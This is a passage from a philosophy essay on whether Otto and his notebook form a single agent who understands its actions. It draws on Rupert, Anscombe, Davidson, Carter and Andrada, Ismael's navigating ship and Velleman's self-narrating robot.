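2. Count how often each mechanism appears among the high ones.
3. Look for a gap between the mechanisms that appear often and those that appear seldom. The ones that appear often make up the cognitive system.

This invented example leaves out sets of more than two mechanisms. A woman uses attention and vision whenever she finds her way somewhere, talks to a friend or cooks. She uses a notebook on nine out of ten trips and never for anything else.

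| Probability | Finding her way | Talking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, given attention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention, given vision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Notebook, given attention | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Notebook, given vision | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention, given notebook | 1 | none | none |
| Vision, given notebook | 1 | none | none |

The gap lies between 0.9 and 0. Attention and vision each appear above it eight times and the notebook appears four times, so the notebook is probably not part of her cognitive system. Each further kind of behaviour in which she doesn't use the notebook would add two to the scores of attention and vision and nothing to the notebook's. If she instead used a phone in nine out of ten episodes of all three kinds, attention, vision and the phone would each score twelve, and the phone would be part of the system. Rupert excludes special-purpose tools but allows that something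 like an iPhone could be part of someone's cognitive system.

This is a significant concession. Rupert usually argues against extended cognition that we already have to recognize a cognitive system inside the skin, and that adding a second one that includes the notebook explains nothing more. He grants that this argument fails if an extended system is integrated in the same way as the internal one. Most people's notebooks would not qualify, but Otto relies on his for almost everything he does, which makes it much more like the phone in the example.

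The measure may give too high a score to tools that people use only occasionally. Suppose the woman also consults her notebook in one conversation out of ten and for one meal out of ten. The probability that she uses it while talking is only 0.1, but the probability that she uses her eyes when she uses the notebook is 1. The notebook's score rises to eight, compared with ten each for attention and vision. Rupert suggests discounting probabilities that rest on very few cases, and considering what a mechanism would contribute in realistic circumstances as well as what it has contributed so far. Neither change obviously excludes a tool that someone uses rarely but regularly for years.

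A high score also doesn't guarantee unified reasoning. Clark objected that the measure might break up a mind made of isolated modules, and Rupert replied that the mechanisms need not affect one another, as long as they tend to contribute to the same behaviour. But then two highly integrated parts could hold conflicting information indefinitely without anything revealing the conflict. We might use Rupert's measure to determine whether the notebook belongs to a system, but we would still have to ask whether that system's reasoning is unified.

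### Whether changing parts destroys the agent

Baker thought a hybrid whose parts come and go could not be a lasting person, but the brain's own working parts also come and go. As people age, they shift some tasks from areas towards the back of the cortex to areas towards the front, and Rupert shows how his measure would track this change. If a mechanism works closely with twelve others on some task, it appears twenty-four times among the high probabilities. When it falls out of use, the number drops to twelve, or to zero if we also count what it would no longer do. The system then continues without that mechanism. But Rupert applies his measure to "a subject at a time", so it can't explain what makes the subject in the morning the same one as in the afternoon.

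Rich and Knowlton observe that a court keeps its identity when its judges change. Its current judges must take account of retired judges' decisions and treat them as the court's own. On this model, an agent lasts as long as it retains its commitments and holds itself to them. Otto may swap his notebook for a borrowed map, but throughout the day he still intends to see the exhibition and is still obliged to meet his friend. Changing parts would not destroy such an agent, so Baker's objection to short-lived hybrids fails as a general argument.

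The agent need not include the parts of the system that come and go. The map keeps none of Otto's commitments from one day to the next, while most people's brains keep nearly all of theirs. Otto's notebook is a better candidate for being part of the agent because, given his illness, it may be the only record of some of his plans. If he lost it, he might lose those plans too. Rovane would not require an agent to be permanent. She thinks that a child's first deliberative points of view are short-lived, and that a teenager with one life in a traditional immigrant home and another at an elite school may reason as a different agent in each.

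### Whether groups are a fair model

A notebook, unlike a judge, is not an agent, but that alone doesn't prevent it from being part of one. If Pettit and Rovane are right about groups, an agent can have widely separated parts and no single consciousness. That would remove two common reasons for denying that Otto and his notebook form a single agent.

But the argument for treating a group as a *further* agent depends on the group having several members. The three workers' company has a view of its own because its conclusion can differ from what every member thinks. Judge A could write an opinion holding the defendant liable, and correctly explain why this follows from the court's findings, while still believing that there was no breach. Otto's view cannot differ in this way from that of the system he forms with his notebook. Suppose one page records that the museum closes on Tuesdays and another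 that his visit is on a Tuesday. Nobody has concluded that the museum will be closed until Otto puts the two together, and that conclusion is then his own, with no second point of view for it to belong to.

The model therefore fits the coach John Wooden and his wife better than it fits Otto. Besides reminding him of names, she could tell him when he was about to make a mistake, and they could weigh what each knew and reach a decision that neither would have made alone. Pettit has separately set out when a group of this kind is fit to be held responsible. In Otto's case, rational unity could at most establish that the notebook is part of the one agent who already existed. Whether it is depends on how closely it is integrated with the rest of him.

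## Whether acting requires knowing what one is doing

Baker assumes in her third question that an agent must understand what it is doing as it acts. If she was wrong, Otto and his notebook might act for reasons without understanding themselves. People do many things without knowing it, such as waking the neighbours or wearing out their shoes. The assumption is plausible only for intentional actions, and its best-known defender is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

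### Anscombe's question

Anscombe (1957) argues in *Intention* that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question still applies if the agent answers "For no particular reason" or "I don't know why I did it", but not if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that". If a man sawing a plank gives this last answer when a neighbour asks why he is making such a noise, he was sawing intentionally but not making the noise intentionally, although the two are one action. Anscombe concludes that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and in the same act struck his father unintentionally.

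In Anscombe's main example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water. He is pumping to fill a house's water supply, and filling it to poison the people inside. These are all descriptions of the same action, and each gives the intention behind the one before. However, knowing that one is doing something is not sufficient for doing it intentionally. Anscombe also considers a man who knows that the water is poisonous but says he doesn't care and is only doing his job. By her definition, this reply does not make the poisoning intentional, though she doubts that people can settle what they intend just by announcing it.

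Anscombe holds that agents have practical knowledge of their intentional actions. *Ballistic Action* notes that she herself asks how someone could know without looking that she is painting a wall yellow. The person may know only her *intention* without looking, and have to look to find out what is happening. But Anscombe refuses to divide the action into an inner act of will and an outer result. She compares a man who buys what is on his shopping list with a detective who follows him and lists what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the purchases, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match them, the mistake is in what he did. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list because it sets the standard for the action instead of reporting it.

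Anscombe also imagines someone directing a project that he cannot see. He knows what the workers are doing because he gave the orders, but it is hard to call this knowledge if they ignore him. John McDowell, in a passage that Özaltun quotes, answers that an intention contains knowledge only if what the agent says is happening is in fact happening. A painter who has picked up the wrong tin does not know that she is painting the wall yellow, even if she sincerely says that she is.

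### The man with the carbon paper

Donald Davidson offered a famous counterexample to the claim that acting requires knowing what one is doing. A man writes on a stack of carbon paper, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. He neither knows nor believes with any confidence that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the man is succeeding, he is "certainly doing it intentionally" (quoted in Shepherd and Carter 2022).

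Michael Thompson and Will Small have defended Anscombe by distinguishing two versions of the story, as Kirley (2022) explains in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*. In the ordinary version, the man can check the stack afterwards and write again on any sheets that took no impression. He then knows all along that he is making ten copies, even if he doesn't know whether his first attempt will produce them all. Likewise, a woman can know that she is driving to a friend's house even while she is taking a wrong turn. This also suggests an answer to an objection that Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, considers more powerful than Davidson's. The objection is that there is no fact about whether an action will succeed until it is over, so the agent cannot know that it will. The answer would be that she can still know what she is in the middle of doing.

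In the other version, the man has only one attempt. Thompson and Small grant that he does not know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. They compare him to someone who wins a lottery. Kirley objects that the two kinds of luck are different. A player who wins if a die shows any number except the one she named has five chances in six. She would hardly be surprised to win, but winning would still be a matter of luck. But a nervous dancer may expect to miss a difficult move that she has mastered in practice. If she gets it right, she surprises herself but has still done it intentionally. The copier resembles the dancer if he has an ability he could use again. Kirley thinks Thompson and Small tacitly assume that anyone who knows how to do something also knows that they know how, and the dancer shows that this is false.

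Kirley also describes an argument by Piñeros Glasscock that does not depend on unusual cases. It applies to the copier roughly as follows. Suppose the man's pressure slowly weakens until the bottom sheet no longer takes an impression. Just before that point he is still making ten copies, but he cannot tell that moment from the next, when he is not. His belief that he is making ten copies is therefore true by too narrow a margin to count as knowledge. Beddor and Pavese reply that some knowledge requirement can be kept despite this argument, provided that no type of action is intentional by its nature.

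Even if Davidson is right, his copier knows that he is writing and what he is trying to achieve. The example counts against the claim that agents must know their actions under *every* description under which those actions are intentional. Baker needs only the weaker claim that agents must know their actions under some description. But this weaker requirement is also easier for an extended system to meet. The system could meet it, as the copier does, even if it were ignorant of much of what it was doing.

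### Otto's walk

Suppose Otto's notebook gives the museum's address as 53rd Street and also contains his plan, written this morning, to see the exhibition today. As he walks, he forgets first the address and then the plan.

| Time | What happens | What Otto can say he is doing without looking it up |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | He reads both entries and sets out | Walking to 53rd Street to visit the museum |
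| 10:15 | He has forgotten the address | Walking to the museum |
| 10:25 | He has also forgotten the plan | Walking |
| 10:30 | He reads both entries again | Walking to 53rd Street to visit the museum |

At 10:15 Otto is still going to the museum intentionally, because he can say that this is why he is walking. He may no longer be walking to 53rd Street intentionally, unless the entry counts as his knowledge of where he is heading. But he does not need to know the street to go to the museum intentionally, just as a tourist can follow the signs to a cathedral on purpose without knowing what street it is on. The address is also an ordinary fact that Otto uses, not practical knowledge. If the notebook has 51st Street instead, the mistake is in the notebook, as it would be in the detective's list.

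Otto's plan is more promising. If he wanders into a cinema instead, the mistake is in what he does rather than in the plan. The plan therefore works like the shopper's list, which is also an object outside the head that its owner has to read. So on Anscombe's account, a written entry can set the standard for an action.

This is harder to maintain at 10:25. If asked why he is walking, Otto says "I don't know, let me look", which Anscombe's test allows. But if asked why he is going to the museum, he can only say that he didn't know he was. By her test, he is now walking intentionally but not going to the museum intentionally. A defender of the extended mind may answer that the knowledge is still in the notebook. Yet the plan was in the notebook before Otto left home, and would still be there if he sat down on a bench, so it cannot amount to knowing that he is now on his way. Inga, by contrast,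 remembers both her plan and that she has set out. Otto could write "10:00, left for the museum" and infer at 10:25 that he is probably still going there, but a detective who read the same line could infer the same thing.

In a broad sense, Otto may still be on his way to the museum at 10:25, just as someone on a long drive is still driving to her destination while she sleeps at a motel. But if someone woke her, she could say where she was going, while Otto would have to look it up.

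### Whether stored knowledge can guide an action

Carter and Andrada (2024), in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, argue that this difference should not matter. They take no position on whether intentional action requires knowledge. Their claim is that those who think it does should let some of that knowledge lie outside the head. The appeal of the requirement is that it explains control. A clown who tumbles on purpose knows what he is doing, whereas someone who trips does not. They then argue as follows:

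1. Inga is driving from New York to Los Angeles, which takes about fifty hours in normal traffic. If intentional action requires knowledge, she knows throughout that she is doing this.
2. She cannot be thinking about it the whole time. She need not even be thinking about the step she is taking. Sarah Paul describes a driver who goes home on autopilot, turning and signalling for good reasons, with no belief at the time that he is doing so.
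3. So the knowledge that intentional action requires must sometimes be in memory, available but not currently in mind.
4. Otto makes the same journey and uses his notebook as Inga uses her memory. By the parity principle, what is in the notebook can also be knowledge of the required kind.

The third step is convincing, but the fourth has a problem. Otto's notebook keeps him on Interstate 70 through Missouri, so it clearly contains the route, but the requirement is that he know he is driving to Los Angeles. If he remembers that himself, his brain supplies the knowledge and the notebook supplies only directions. If he doesn't, he is in the same position as on his walk at 10:25.

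Carter and Andrada have a better case when they consider the idea that people can do intentionally only what they know *how* to do. On one account, knowing how to do something means knowing that a particular method is a way to do it. Otto's route to Los Angeles is such a method, and it is written in his notebook. A critic could reply that Otto knows another way to get there, which is to follow the directions in his notebook, and that this knowledge is in his head. Clark thinks such extra steps explain nothing, but this one would explain why Otto pulls over to search for the notebook when it slides under the seat.

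In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler rejects the third step because she counts only occurrent (current) states as strictly mental. She argues that the notebook affects what Otto does only by changing his occurrent beliefs. If Otto's twin has "51st Street" in his notebook but misreads it as "53rd", he walks to 53rd Street, just as Otto does. So once we know what each man currently believes, his notebook entry adds nothing to the explanation of where he goes.

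This argument proves too much. Once we hold fixed the nerve signals to Otto's legs, his current beliefs make no further difference to where he walks, but nobody concludes that those beliefs aren't mental. Paul's driver also seems to act on reasons he isn't thinking about. And if practical knowledge had to be occurrent, Inga would stop knowing where she was going whenever she listened to the radio. Gertler counts stored states as mental in a derivative sense, because they can become occurrent or shape occurrent thought. Perhaps knowledge of a long action requires only such states, but then, on her view, Otto's notebook entries would also qualify.

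Brogaard (2014), in *A Partial Defense of Extended Knowledge*, instead attacks the comparison in the fourth step. Inga and Otto behave alike only if we describe their behaviour just as walking to 53rd Street. Brogaard's Otto keeps stopping to read his notebook, and the best explanation is that he doesn't remember where the museum is and learns it anew each time. She adds Olga, who thinks the museum is on either 43rd or 53rd Street, comes to 53rd first and finds it there. Olga also walks to 53rd Street, but does not share Inga's belief. Clark and Chalmers could answer that reading is how Otto remembers. That might be right for an Otto who looked things up as unthinkingly as they suppose. But an Otto who has no idea at 10:25 that he is going to a museum, and finds out at 10:30, has surely learned something.

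### Finding out one's own mind by reading

Suppose a friend asks Otto whether he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, and he looks in his notebook before saying that he does. In *Extending Introspection*, Schwengerer assumes that the entry is Otto's belief and asks how he knows that he has it. Reading the notebook doesn't seem to be ordinary introspection, because the friend could read the page just as reliably. Otto also isn't inferring his belief from his behaviour, as people do when they work out what others believe, because what he reads is itself part of the belief.

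Schwengerer proposes that this is a distinct kind of self-knowledge, gained by following the rule "If your notebook contains a statement, believe that you believe it." Otto cannot go wrong by following this rule because he automatically accepts what he reads, so by the time he concludes that he believes the statement, he does. This gives him a real but small advantage over other people in knowing what he believes. The friend can follow a similar rule about Otto, but has no guarantee of access to the notebook and cannot tell from the page whether Otto has the belief in mind at the moment.

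Gertler thinks it is too small. If Otto shared the notebook with a twin brother, Ingo, who trusted every entry as he did, each would have the same access to the other's stored beliefs as to his own. She also imagines that someone briefly replaces the notebook with a copy that puts the museum on 51st Street. Otto reads the copy and says that he believes the museum is there. By Schwengerer's rule he is right, since he now believes it. But if he meant to report what he believed *before* he looked, he is wrong and had no way to tell. The rule guarantees a true answer partly because following it gives Otto the belief he reports.

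That feature is more useful for plans. Schwengerer leaves open how extended beliefs fit with theories that base self-knowledge on agency, but one can construct a practical version of the rule: if your notebook contains a plan for now, adopt it, and believe that you are carrying it out. When Otto reads his plan at 10:30 and adopts it, he helps make it true that he is going to the museum. Ingo could read the same line and predict where Otto will go, but that would not make Otto go there. So Otto has a kind of authority over his plan that he lacks over the address. The practical rule can still fail, because Otto may adopt the plan and walk in the wrong direction. It also works only from 10:30 onwards, so it doesn't show that he knew where he was going five minutes earlier.

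A rational agent must also be able to read a plan and decide against it. If a man automatically adopts every plan he finds in his notebook, he will do whatever the last person to write in it wanted. This is worse than trusting the notebook about addresses, which may occasionally get him lost.

### Whether skill can include a device

On a rival account, knowing how to do something is an ability rather than knowledge of a fact. Carter and Andrada argue that such abilities can also be extended, and compare three decorators who each choose excellent colours for a museum. Amy has normal colour vision. Charles is colour-blind, chooses at random and gets lucky. Neil, modelled on Neil Harbisson, hears colours through an implanted device. Neil surely coordinates the colours as intentionally as Amy does, but he could not tell the colours apart without the device. Carter and Andrada conclude that his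 skill rests partly on the device.

One could object that the skill is in Neil and that he needs the device to use it, as a tennis player needs a racket. Carter and Andrada reply by comparing Neil, on a day without his device, to someone who would be bad at identifying colours even with one. Neil retains a skill that the other person lacks, and they think this is easier to explain if the device is part of the skill's basis, though they grant that their opponents can give a coherent account of the case. But the comparison seems to support the objection, because whatever Neil retains without the device must be in him, presumably the results of his practice.

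Brogaard, who denies that Otto's beliefs extend, accepts that practical skills can. Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues trained monkeys in the United States to walk on a treadmill and sent their brain signals to Japan, where the signals made a much larger robot walk. The monkeys watched pictures of the robot's legs, and the researchers rewarded them for correct steps. When the treadmill stopped, the monkeys kept making the robot walk. Brogaard concludes that the robot's capacities were part of the monkeys' knowledge of how to make it walk. She thinks that some knowledge *of action* extends too, because part of knowing an action is being able to imitate it.

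Knowing how an action goes, however, is different from knowing that one is performing it, which is the knowledge Anscombe means. A monkey could have learned to move the robot while knowing only that it was earning a reward. Brogaard also says that bodily ability, not mental representation, extends beyond the skin in these cases. Her argument could therefore show that an extended system has skills without showing that it understands what it is doing with them.

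### Unnoticed use and the need to check

To rely on the address, Otto must also know that the museum is on 53rd Street. *What 'Extended Me' Knows* (Clark 2015) describes a conflict that this requirement raises for defenders of the extended mind. Many philosophers think that a true belief counts as knowledge only if its truth is to the believer's credit. In Duncan Pritchard's example, Temp reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer. A hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading, so Temp's beliefs are always true, but he does not know the temperature. Pritchard holds that knowledge must come from a reliable process that belongs to the person's own cognitive character, so that the person deserves a significant degree of credit for reaching the truth. He thinks Otto meets this condition because Otto noticed that his memory was failing and deliberately adopted the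 notebook to make up for it.

Clark points out that he and Chalmers deliberately left this awareness out of Otto's story. People don't usually inspect their own memory before trusting it, and the notebook is supposed to play the same role as memory. The more carefully Otto checks it, the more it looks like a tool he is using. But if he never checks it, it is hard to see why he should get credit for its accuracy. It seems, then, that Otto can't both know the address and have an extended mind.

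Clark answers that the brain can check whether a source is reliable without the person noticing. He relies on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver, corrects itself when it is wrong, and estimates how far to trust each source of information. In fog, for example, it relies less on sight. Clark imagines a second Temp, whose helper takes every Wednesday off. Her brain comes to associate signs that it is Wednesday, such as the word on her computer screen, with bad readings. She then ignores the thermometer on Wednesdays without having thought about its reliability. If the helper began to take Tuesdays off instead, her brain would gradually adjust. Otto's brain could assess his notebook the same way it assesses his memory. Clark describes this as a subpersonal kind of intellectual virtue, or equally as a reliable process for judging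 which processes are reliable.

This might work for Otto with the notes he makes when drunk, which Adams and Maher describe. Their untidy handwriting might come to play the same role as the word "Wednesday", and Otto would find himself passing over the restaurants they recommend. This seems a sensible response to poor evidence, and it may be enough for his remaining beliefs about restaurants to count as knowledge. It would not catch a single forged entry in neat handwriting, but Inga's brain might not catch a single false memory either, so the parity between Otto and Inga survives.

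But if a friend asks Otto why he never goes to those restaurants, he will say he didn't know he was avoiding them. By Anscombe's test, he is not avoiding them intentionally. Clark's mechanism can therefore help explain how Otto knows facts about the world, but the kind of understanding Baker asked about requires something more. Clark accepts that conscious thought makes a difference here. A person whose calculator gives an answer far from her rough estimate can ask whether the device is faulty or she pressed the wrong key. Clark doubts she could do so without some access to how she is solving the problem.

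Facchin argues in *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing* that Clark's theory suggests people pay attention to mind-extending tools when they use them, which conflicts with the common requirement that such tools go unnoticed. Smart, Andrada and Clowes challenge that requirement in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. They seem to have a point, because a woman who doubts her memory of a name and runs through the alphabet to test it is attending to her memory, but the memory is still hers.

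A better way to ease the conflict is to require only that Otto be able to notice when something is wrong. Orestis Palermos proposes that people may trust their abilities without reflection as long as they would notice a problem and respond to it. Clark considers even this too demanding. He cites Fred Adams's example of people with replacement lenses in their eyes, who can immediately trust what they see without knowing what makes the lenses reliable. But those people could still notice if their sight became blurred, which is all Palermos requires. Otto could likewise use his notebook without reflection on most days and examine it if he found no museum at the address.

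Practical knowledge makes unnoticed use even easier to accept. When Otto says at 10:00 that he is walking to 53rd Street because the museum is there, he need not mention his notebook, just as Inga need not mention her memory. At 10:30 he takes the notebook out to find out where he is going. By Clark's standard, the notebook is least like a part of him at that moment, which is the only time he depends on it to know what he is doing.

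## Whether a system made of parts can understand itself

Otto might have known at 10:25 where he was going if he had had a better notebook. But Baker's objection that a grab bag of tools cannot understand itself would still apply, because it is about what the system is made of.

In its simplest form, the objection runs as follows:

1. An extended system is a collection of parts.
2. None of these parts understands what it is doing.
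3. A collection understands what it is doing only if at least one of its parts does.
4. So an extended system does not understand what it is doing.

The first premise is true, but it doesn't show that an extended system can't understand itself, since a human body is also a collection of parts. The phrase "grab bag" suggests that the parts are unrelated, which is not how Clark describes a person working out a sum on paper.

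The second premise seems false for Otto and his notebook, because Otto is one of the two parts and he often understands what he is doing. To make it true, we have to divide Otto into parts too, as Clark does when he counts brain circuits among a person's tools. No single circuit knows that it is helping someone get to a museum. But the same is true of Inga's circuits, and she has no notebook. In a talk quoted in *Daniel C. Dennett* (Downes 2014), Dennett describes a brain as roughly 100 billion neurons, each "dumber than a termite". The third premise would then imply that neither Inga nor anyone else understands what they are doing.

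Baker has to reject the third premise herself. She thinks a person has a first-person perspective although no part of the person's body has one in its own right. She could not save the premise by finding one special part that does the understanding. That part would either have parts of its own, which would raise the same question, or have none, like an immaterial soul, which Baker does not believe in. She could say that the parts of Otto's body constitute a person while his body and notebook together constitute nothing. But that is her general view of persons, and the remark about tools does not support it.

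### The story that comes too late

A better argument starts from the story that, on Dennett's view, people tell about themselves. If nobody is in charge of the collection, this story seems to be all the understanding it has. The argument would then be:

1. To understand what it is doing while doing it, a system must have some grasp of its action as it acts, and this grasp must help to guide the action.
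2. A collection with nobody in charge has only a story about its actions, which some of its parts piece together afterwards.
3. A story pieced together afterwards cannot guide the action it describes.
4. So such a collection does not understand what it is doing while doing it.

Baker argued that people must exist before they can tell stories about their lives. If so, it seems that a self could not be the product of its own story.

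The first premise restates, in terms of guidance, the idea that agents have practical knowledge. The second depends on a picture of the mind that Humphrey and Dennett (1989), in *Speaking for Our Selves*, illustrate with a termite colony. Each termite does the work of its caste and responds to the termites around it, and none has a plan of the mound. Yet the colony builds elaborate mounds, learns its territory, organizes foraging expeditions and raids other colonies, which so impressed some observers that they credited it with a group soul. Humphrey and Dennett suggest that a brain might likewise produce purposeful behaviour through many subsystems working without a supervisor. Dennett later used the architect Antoni Gaudí to show a puzzle that this comparison leaves, in a passage reproduced in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017). Gaudí's church in Barcelona can look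 rather like a termite mound, but he had a plan for it, even though his brain was itself a colony of neurons that understood nothing.

Dennett comes close to accepting Baker's argument in one passage about his story-writing robot. He says that the robot's computer doesn't know what it is doing, and that the reader's brain "doesn't know what it's doing either" (quoted in Velleman's *Self to Self* (2020)). This leaves open whether the whole person knows what she is doing. But if her account of what she is doing has no effect on what she does, it is hard to see how she could have the kind of knowledge Baker asked about.

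In their 1989 paper, Humphrey and Dennett also compare a person to the United States. A visitor to Washington who asked for Mr American Self would find only departments and agencies that work fairly independently of one another. But the country also has a president, who speaks for it to other nations and represents its parts to each other. They think nations, unlike termite colonies, need such a figure to survive, and that people need one too. They call the figure in a person a "Head of Mind" and give it a real but limited causal role. So even on their view, the story a person tells has some effect.

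### A ship that steers by a map

The philosopher Jenann Ismael concentrates on the termites and asks what they leave out. Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, agrees with Dennett that the brain contains no inner supervisor and that its self-portrait is the work of many subsystems. She denies that the portrait is therefore a fiction with no influence on behaviour. Her example, which she takes over from Dennett, is a ship that steers by a map. By "ship" she means the vessel together with its crew, instruments and computers. It finds its way by repeating a cycle:

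1. The crew take sightings and instrument readings.
2. They convert these into the ship's coordinates and place a small model of the ship at that point on a map of the surrounding waters.
3. An officer or a computer compares this position with the destination, and uses the map to work out and compare possible routes.
4. The result is an order, such as to head due north.
5. The crew turn the order into operations on the engines and rudder, the ship moves, and the cycle starts again.

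Ismael argues that a ship can be guided without anyone on board understanding the voyage. She supposes that the crew are automatons who recognize commands by their form and don't know where the ship is. She then replaces the officers with a computer that chooses the route. Only the map now represents the ship's position, and it still guides the ship. The map doesn't need a screen, which would only let outsiders see what is on it.

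Ismael uses this example to distinguish three kinds of system:

| System | Where information from the senses goes | What controls behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organizing | Directly to separate mechanisms for movement | Those mechanisms, whose combined effect can look planned |
| Navigating | Onto a central map, which the system uses to deliberate | The outcome of the deliberation |
| Dennett's model, as she reads him | Onto a central map, which the system uses to deliberate | Separate mechanisms that bypass the deliberation |

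Suppose someone secretly moves the model ship ten miles east on the map. A navigating ship will change course and may run aground. A ship of the third kind will sail on as before, though its log will now be wrong. It has a picture of itself and goes through the steps of deciding what to do, but its decisions don't control the rudder. A self-organizing ship has no map to tamper with. Only the navigating ship acts on its picture of itself, since changing the picture changes what the ship does.

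This is a good answer to the second premise of the argument about stories. A system with nobody in charge can still have an account of what it is doing in time for the account to guide it. Such an account is also useful, since a ship that only reacted to its sensors could avoid rocks but would have trouble heading for a port beyond the horizon. Ismael points out that a map lets a system respond differently to the same stimulus when its situation has changed. For example, a ship might need to turn left at a lighthouse on the way out and right at the same lighthouse on the way home.

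She also argues that machinery requiring so many resources would be unlikely to evolve if it did nothing. This is less convincing, because the story might be useful for persuading other people even if it never guided the person who told it. The ship shows only that navigating systems are possible. How closely humans resemble such systems is an empirical question, and Ismael grants that much of what people do doesn't use the map. She compares the map's role to that of the chief executive of a huge bureaucracy that mostly runs itself. She also acknowledges that Dennett elsewhere gives the machinery behind the story a central role in self-control.

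Ismael answers the objection about the teller separately. When a spokesperson announces a decision of the US Supreme Court, the decision belongs to the court, not to any one judge. Ismael thinks that the mind gets a single voice in a similar way, when it combines many streams of information into one account. The voice belongs to the whole system, not to one of its parts or to the machinery that produces it.

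The comparison with a court is imperfect because judges can think and speak before they join one. The example of the automaton crew avoids this problem. A ship has to exist before it can plot its position, so Baker may well be right that a story cannot create its own subject. But the ship did not have to understand where it was before it had a map.

### Acting out one's own story

Ismael's map guides the ship by describing its situation. In "The Self as Narrator", Velleman gives a person's story a more active role, in which telling it can be part of deciding what to do. He accepts Dennett's view that people make up the characters they play, but thinks the resulting stories can be true because people go on to live them out.

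In Dennett's version, Gilbert's story only follows what happens to the robot. Velleman observes that a robot clever enough to send a thank-you note to the people who let it out of a closet could also warn them before going back in. It could say "I'm going into the closet", ask them not to lock the door, and then go in partly because it had said it would.

He next imagines the robot at work in a university department. One of its programs is pushing it towards the supply closet for new batteries, and another is pushing it towards the library to fetch a book for a professor. The robot also tends to keep its story and its behaviour in agreement, and if neither program is much stronger than the other, this tendency can decide where it goes. The robot will then go wherever it announces it is heading, so either announcement would be true if the robot made it.

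The robot chooses between them by working out which would make more sense as the next step, given its circumstances and the programs it knows to be running. Velleman holds that people do much the same with their motives, and that this is what acting for reasons consists in. Someone pottering about the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home", and saying it leads her to leave. She understands what she is doing without having to watch herself do it, because her description of the action helped to bring it about.

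Such descriptions have limited power. If the robot's batteries are nearly flat, announcing a trip to the library may not get it there, just as weakness of will can keep a person from doing what they said they would do.

Velleman uses Dennett's own account of multiple personality to argue that stories do guide people. Humphrey and Dennett suggested that different subsystems take control of a patient's speech at different times, so that listeners seem to hear several selves. But patients are reported to change their walk, handwriting and pursuits as well as what they say, which would be hard to explain if the story affected only their speech. Velleman's argument would still work if therapists created these personalities by suggestion, because a patient who acts out characters suggested by a therapist is also acting out a story. Critics of the diagnosis may raise this possibility, and Humphrey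 and Dennett take it seriously.

Velleman also cites a 1987 experiment in which people who had predicted that they would vote turned out at a higher rate than average. A larger replication later found no such effect, so the experiment is weak evidence that predicting an action makes it more likely. His everyday examples of promises and resolutions are more persuasive.

A case that Velleman discusses in another essay in the book raises a more serious difficulty. The psychologist Prescott Lecky described an intelligent student who could not learn to spell, however much tutoring he got. Lecky thought the student had come to see himself as a poor speller and resisted anything that did not fit this picture. Velleman considers the explanation exaggerated but hopes it is partly right. If it is, doing what makes sense to oneself is not always doing what one has good reason to do. The student may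 understand himself perfectly well and still do better to revise his picture of himself than to live up to it.

This matters for rational agency, but less for Baker's third question, which was only about understanding. Velleman usefully adds to Ismael's reply that the narrator inside the robot can be an ordinary mechanism, while "Gilbert" is the name of the whole robot, which really does the things in the story. The story doesn't have to cover a whole life. Velleman thinks that people mostly tell themselves short, unconnected stories, such as ones about eating a meal or answering the phone. Otto needs only the story of this walk to understand it.

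### What Otto's map would have to show

To navigate as the ship does, Otto needs a picture of his surroundings that shows the museum as his destination and has a mark for himself, showing where he is and what he is in the middle of doing. To keep his promise to his friend, he also needs a record of having made it. Ismael thinks people keep track of their own past because they could not take on commitments or carry out a long plan in stages without an explicit record of it. Otto's notebook can hold all of this except an up-to-date mark. The address and the promise stay the same while he walks, but his position changes, and the notebook won't show the change unless he writes it down.

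Having part of the map on paper does not seem to matter in itself. Ships steered by paper charts for centuries, and somebody had to mark their position on those too. Ismael adds in a note that the boundary between body and environment is soft, so there may be no exact answer to what contributes to a person's voice. It does matter whether the information gets into the cycle. Between 10:25 and 10:30, Otto resembles a ship whose engines are running while its chart lies in a locked drawer, because he has the plan but it is not guiding his actions.

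More capable devices could shorten such gaps. Kammerer (2020) argues in *Self-building technologies* that existing technology could already make people more fully selves than they are now. A device that reminded Otto of his plan whenever he forgot it might be a modest example. A phone could go further by tracking his position, comparing it with his destination and telling him where to turn. He could then get to the museum without knowing where he was going, like the automaton crew. The system of Otto and his phone would be using a representation of its own position to steer. But a self-driving car does the same, and it would be odd to say that the car understands its journey in Baker's sense.

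The phone lacks most of the information that bears on whether Otto should be going to the museum. It stores the route, but perhaps not his promise to his friend, and certainly not the pain in his chest that would be a good reason to turn back. Ismael describes the map as the place where everything a system has explicitly stored can bear on what it does next. Otto brings the route, the promise and the pain together only when he thinks about them. So the phone or notebook may supply part of his map, but the deliberation that the map is for still takes place in him.

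It is also unclear what the mark on Otto's map stands for. The model on the ship's map stands for the whole ship, including the map. When Otto writes "I am going to the museum", "I" seems to mean the man. If he then leaves the notebook in a café, he will say that he is in the street and his notebook is on a table. If "I" does mean only the man, the extended system has been guiding its actions by a representation of one of its parts, which is not quite the same as understanding itself. Otto's way of talking doesn't settle this, because a woman who has taken off her artificial leg will also say that it is in the next room, and it may well be part of her when she wears it. But a defender of the extended agent needs a map that represents a whole that includes the notebook, not just a map written in the notebook.

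### Representing oneself and thinking of oneself as oneself

Baker's best reply to the ship would be that a system can represent itself without thinking of itself as itself, a distinction she already made with her example of the dog. Her article *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, which shares its title with her later book, explains which thoughts the dog lacks. People can think "I am late", but also "I hope that I won't be late", in which they attribute to themselves a thought about themselves. By this standard, the ship falls even further short than the dog, because its map shows one ship among others and nothing marks that ship as "me".

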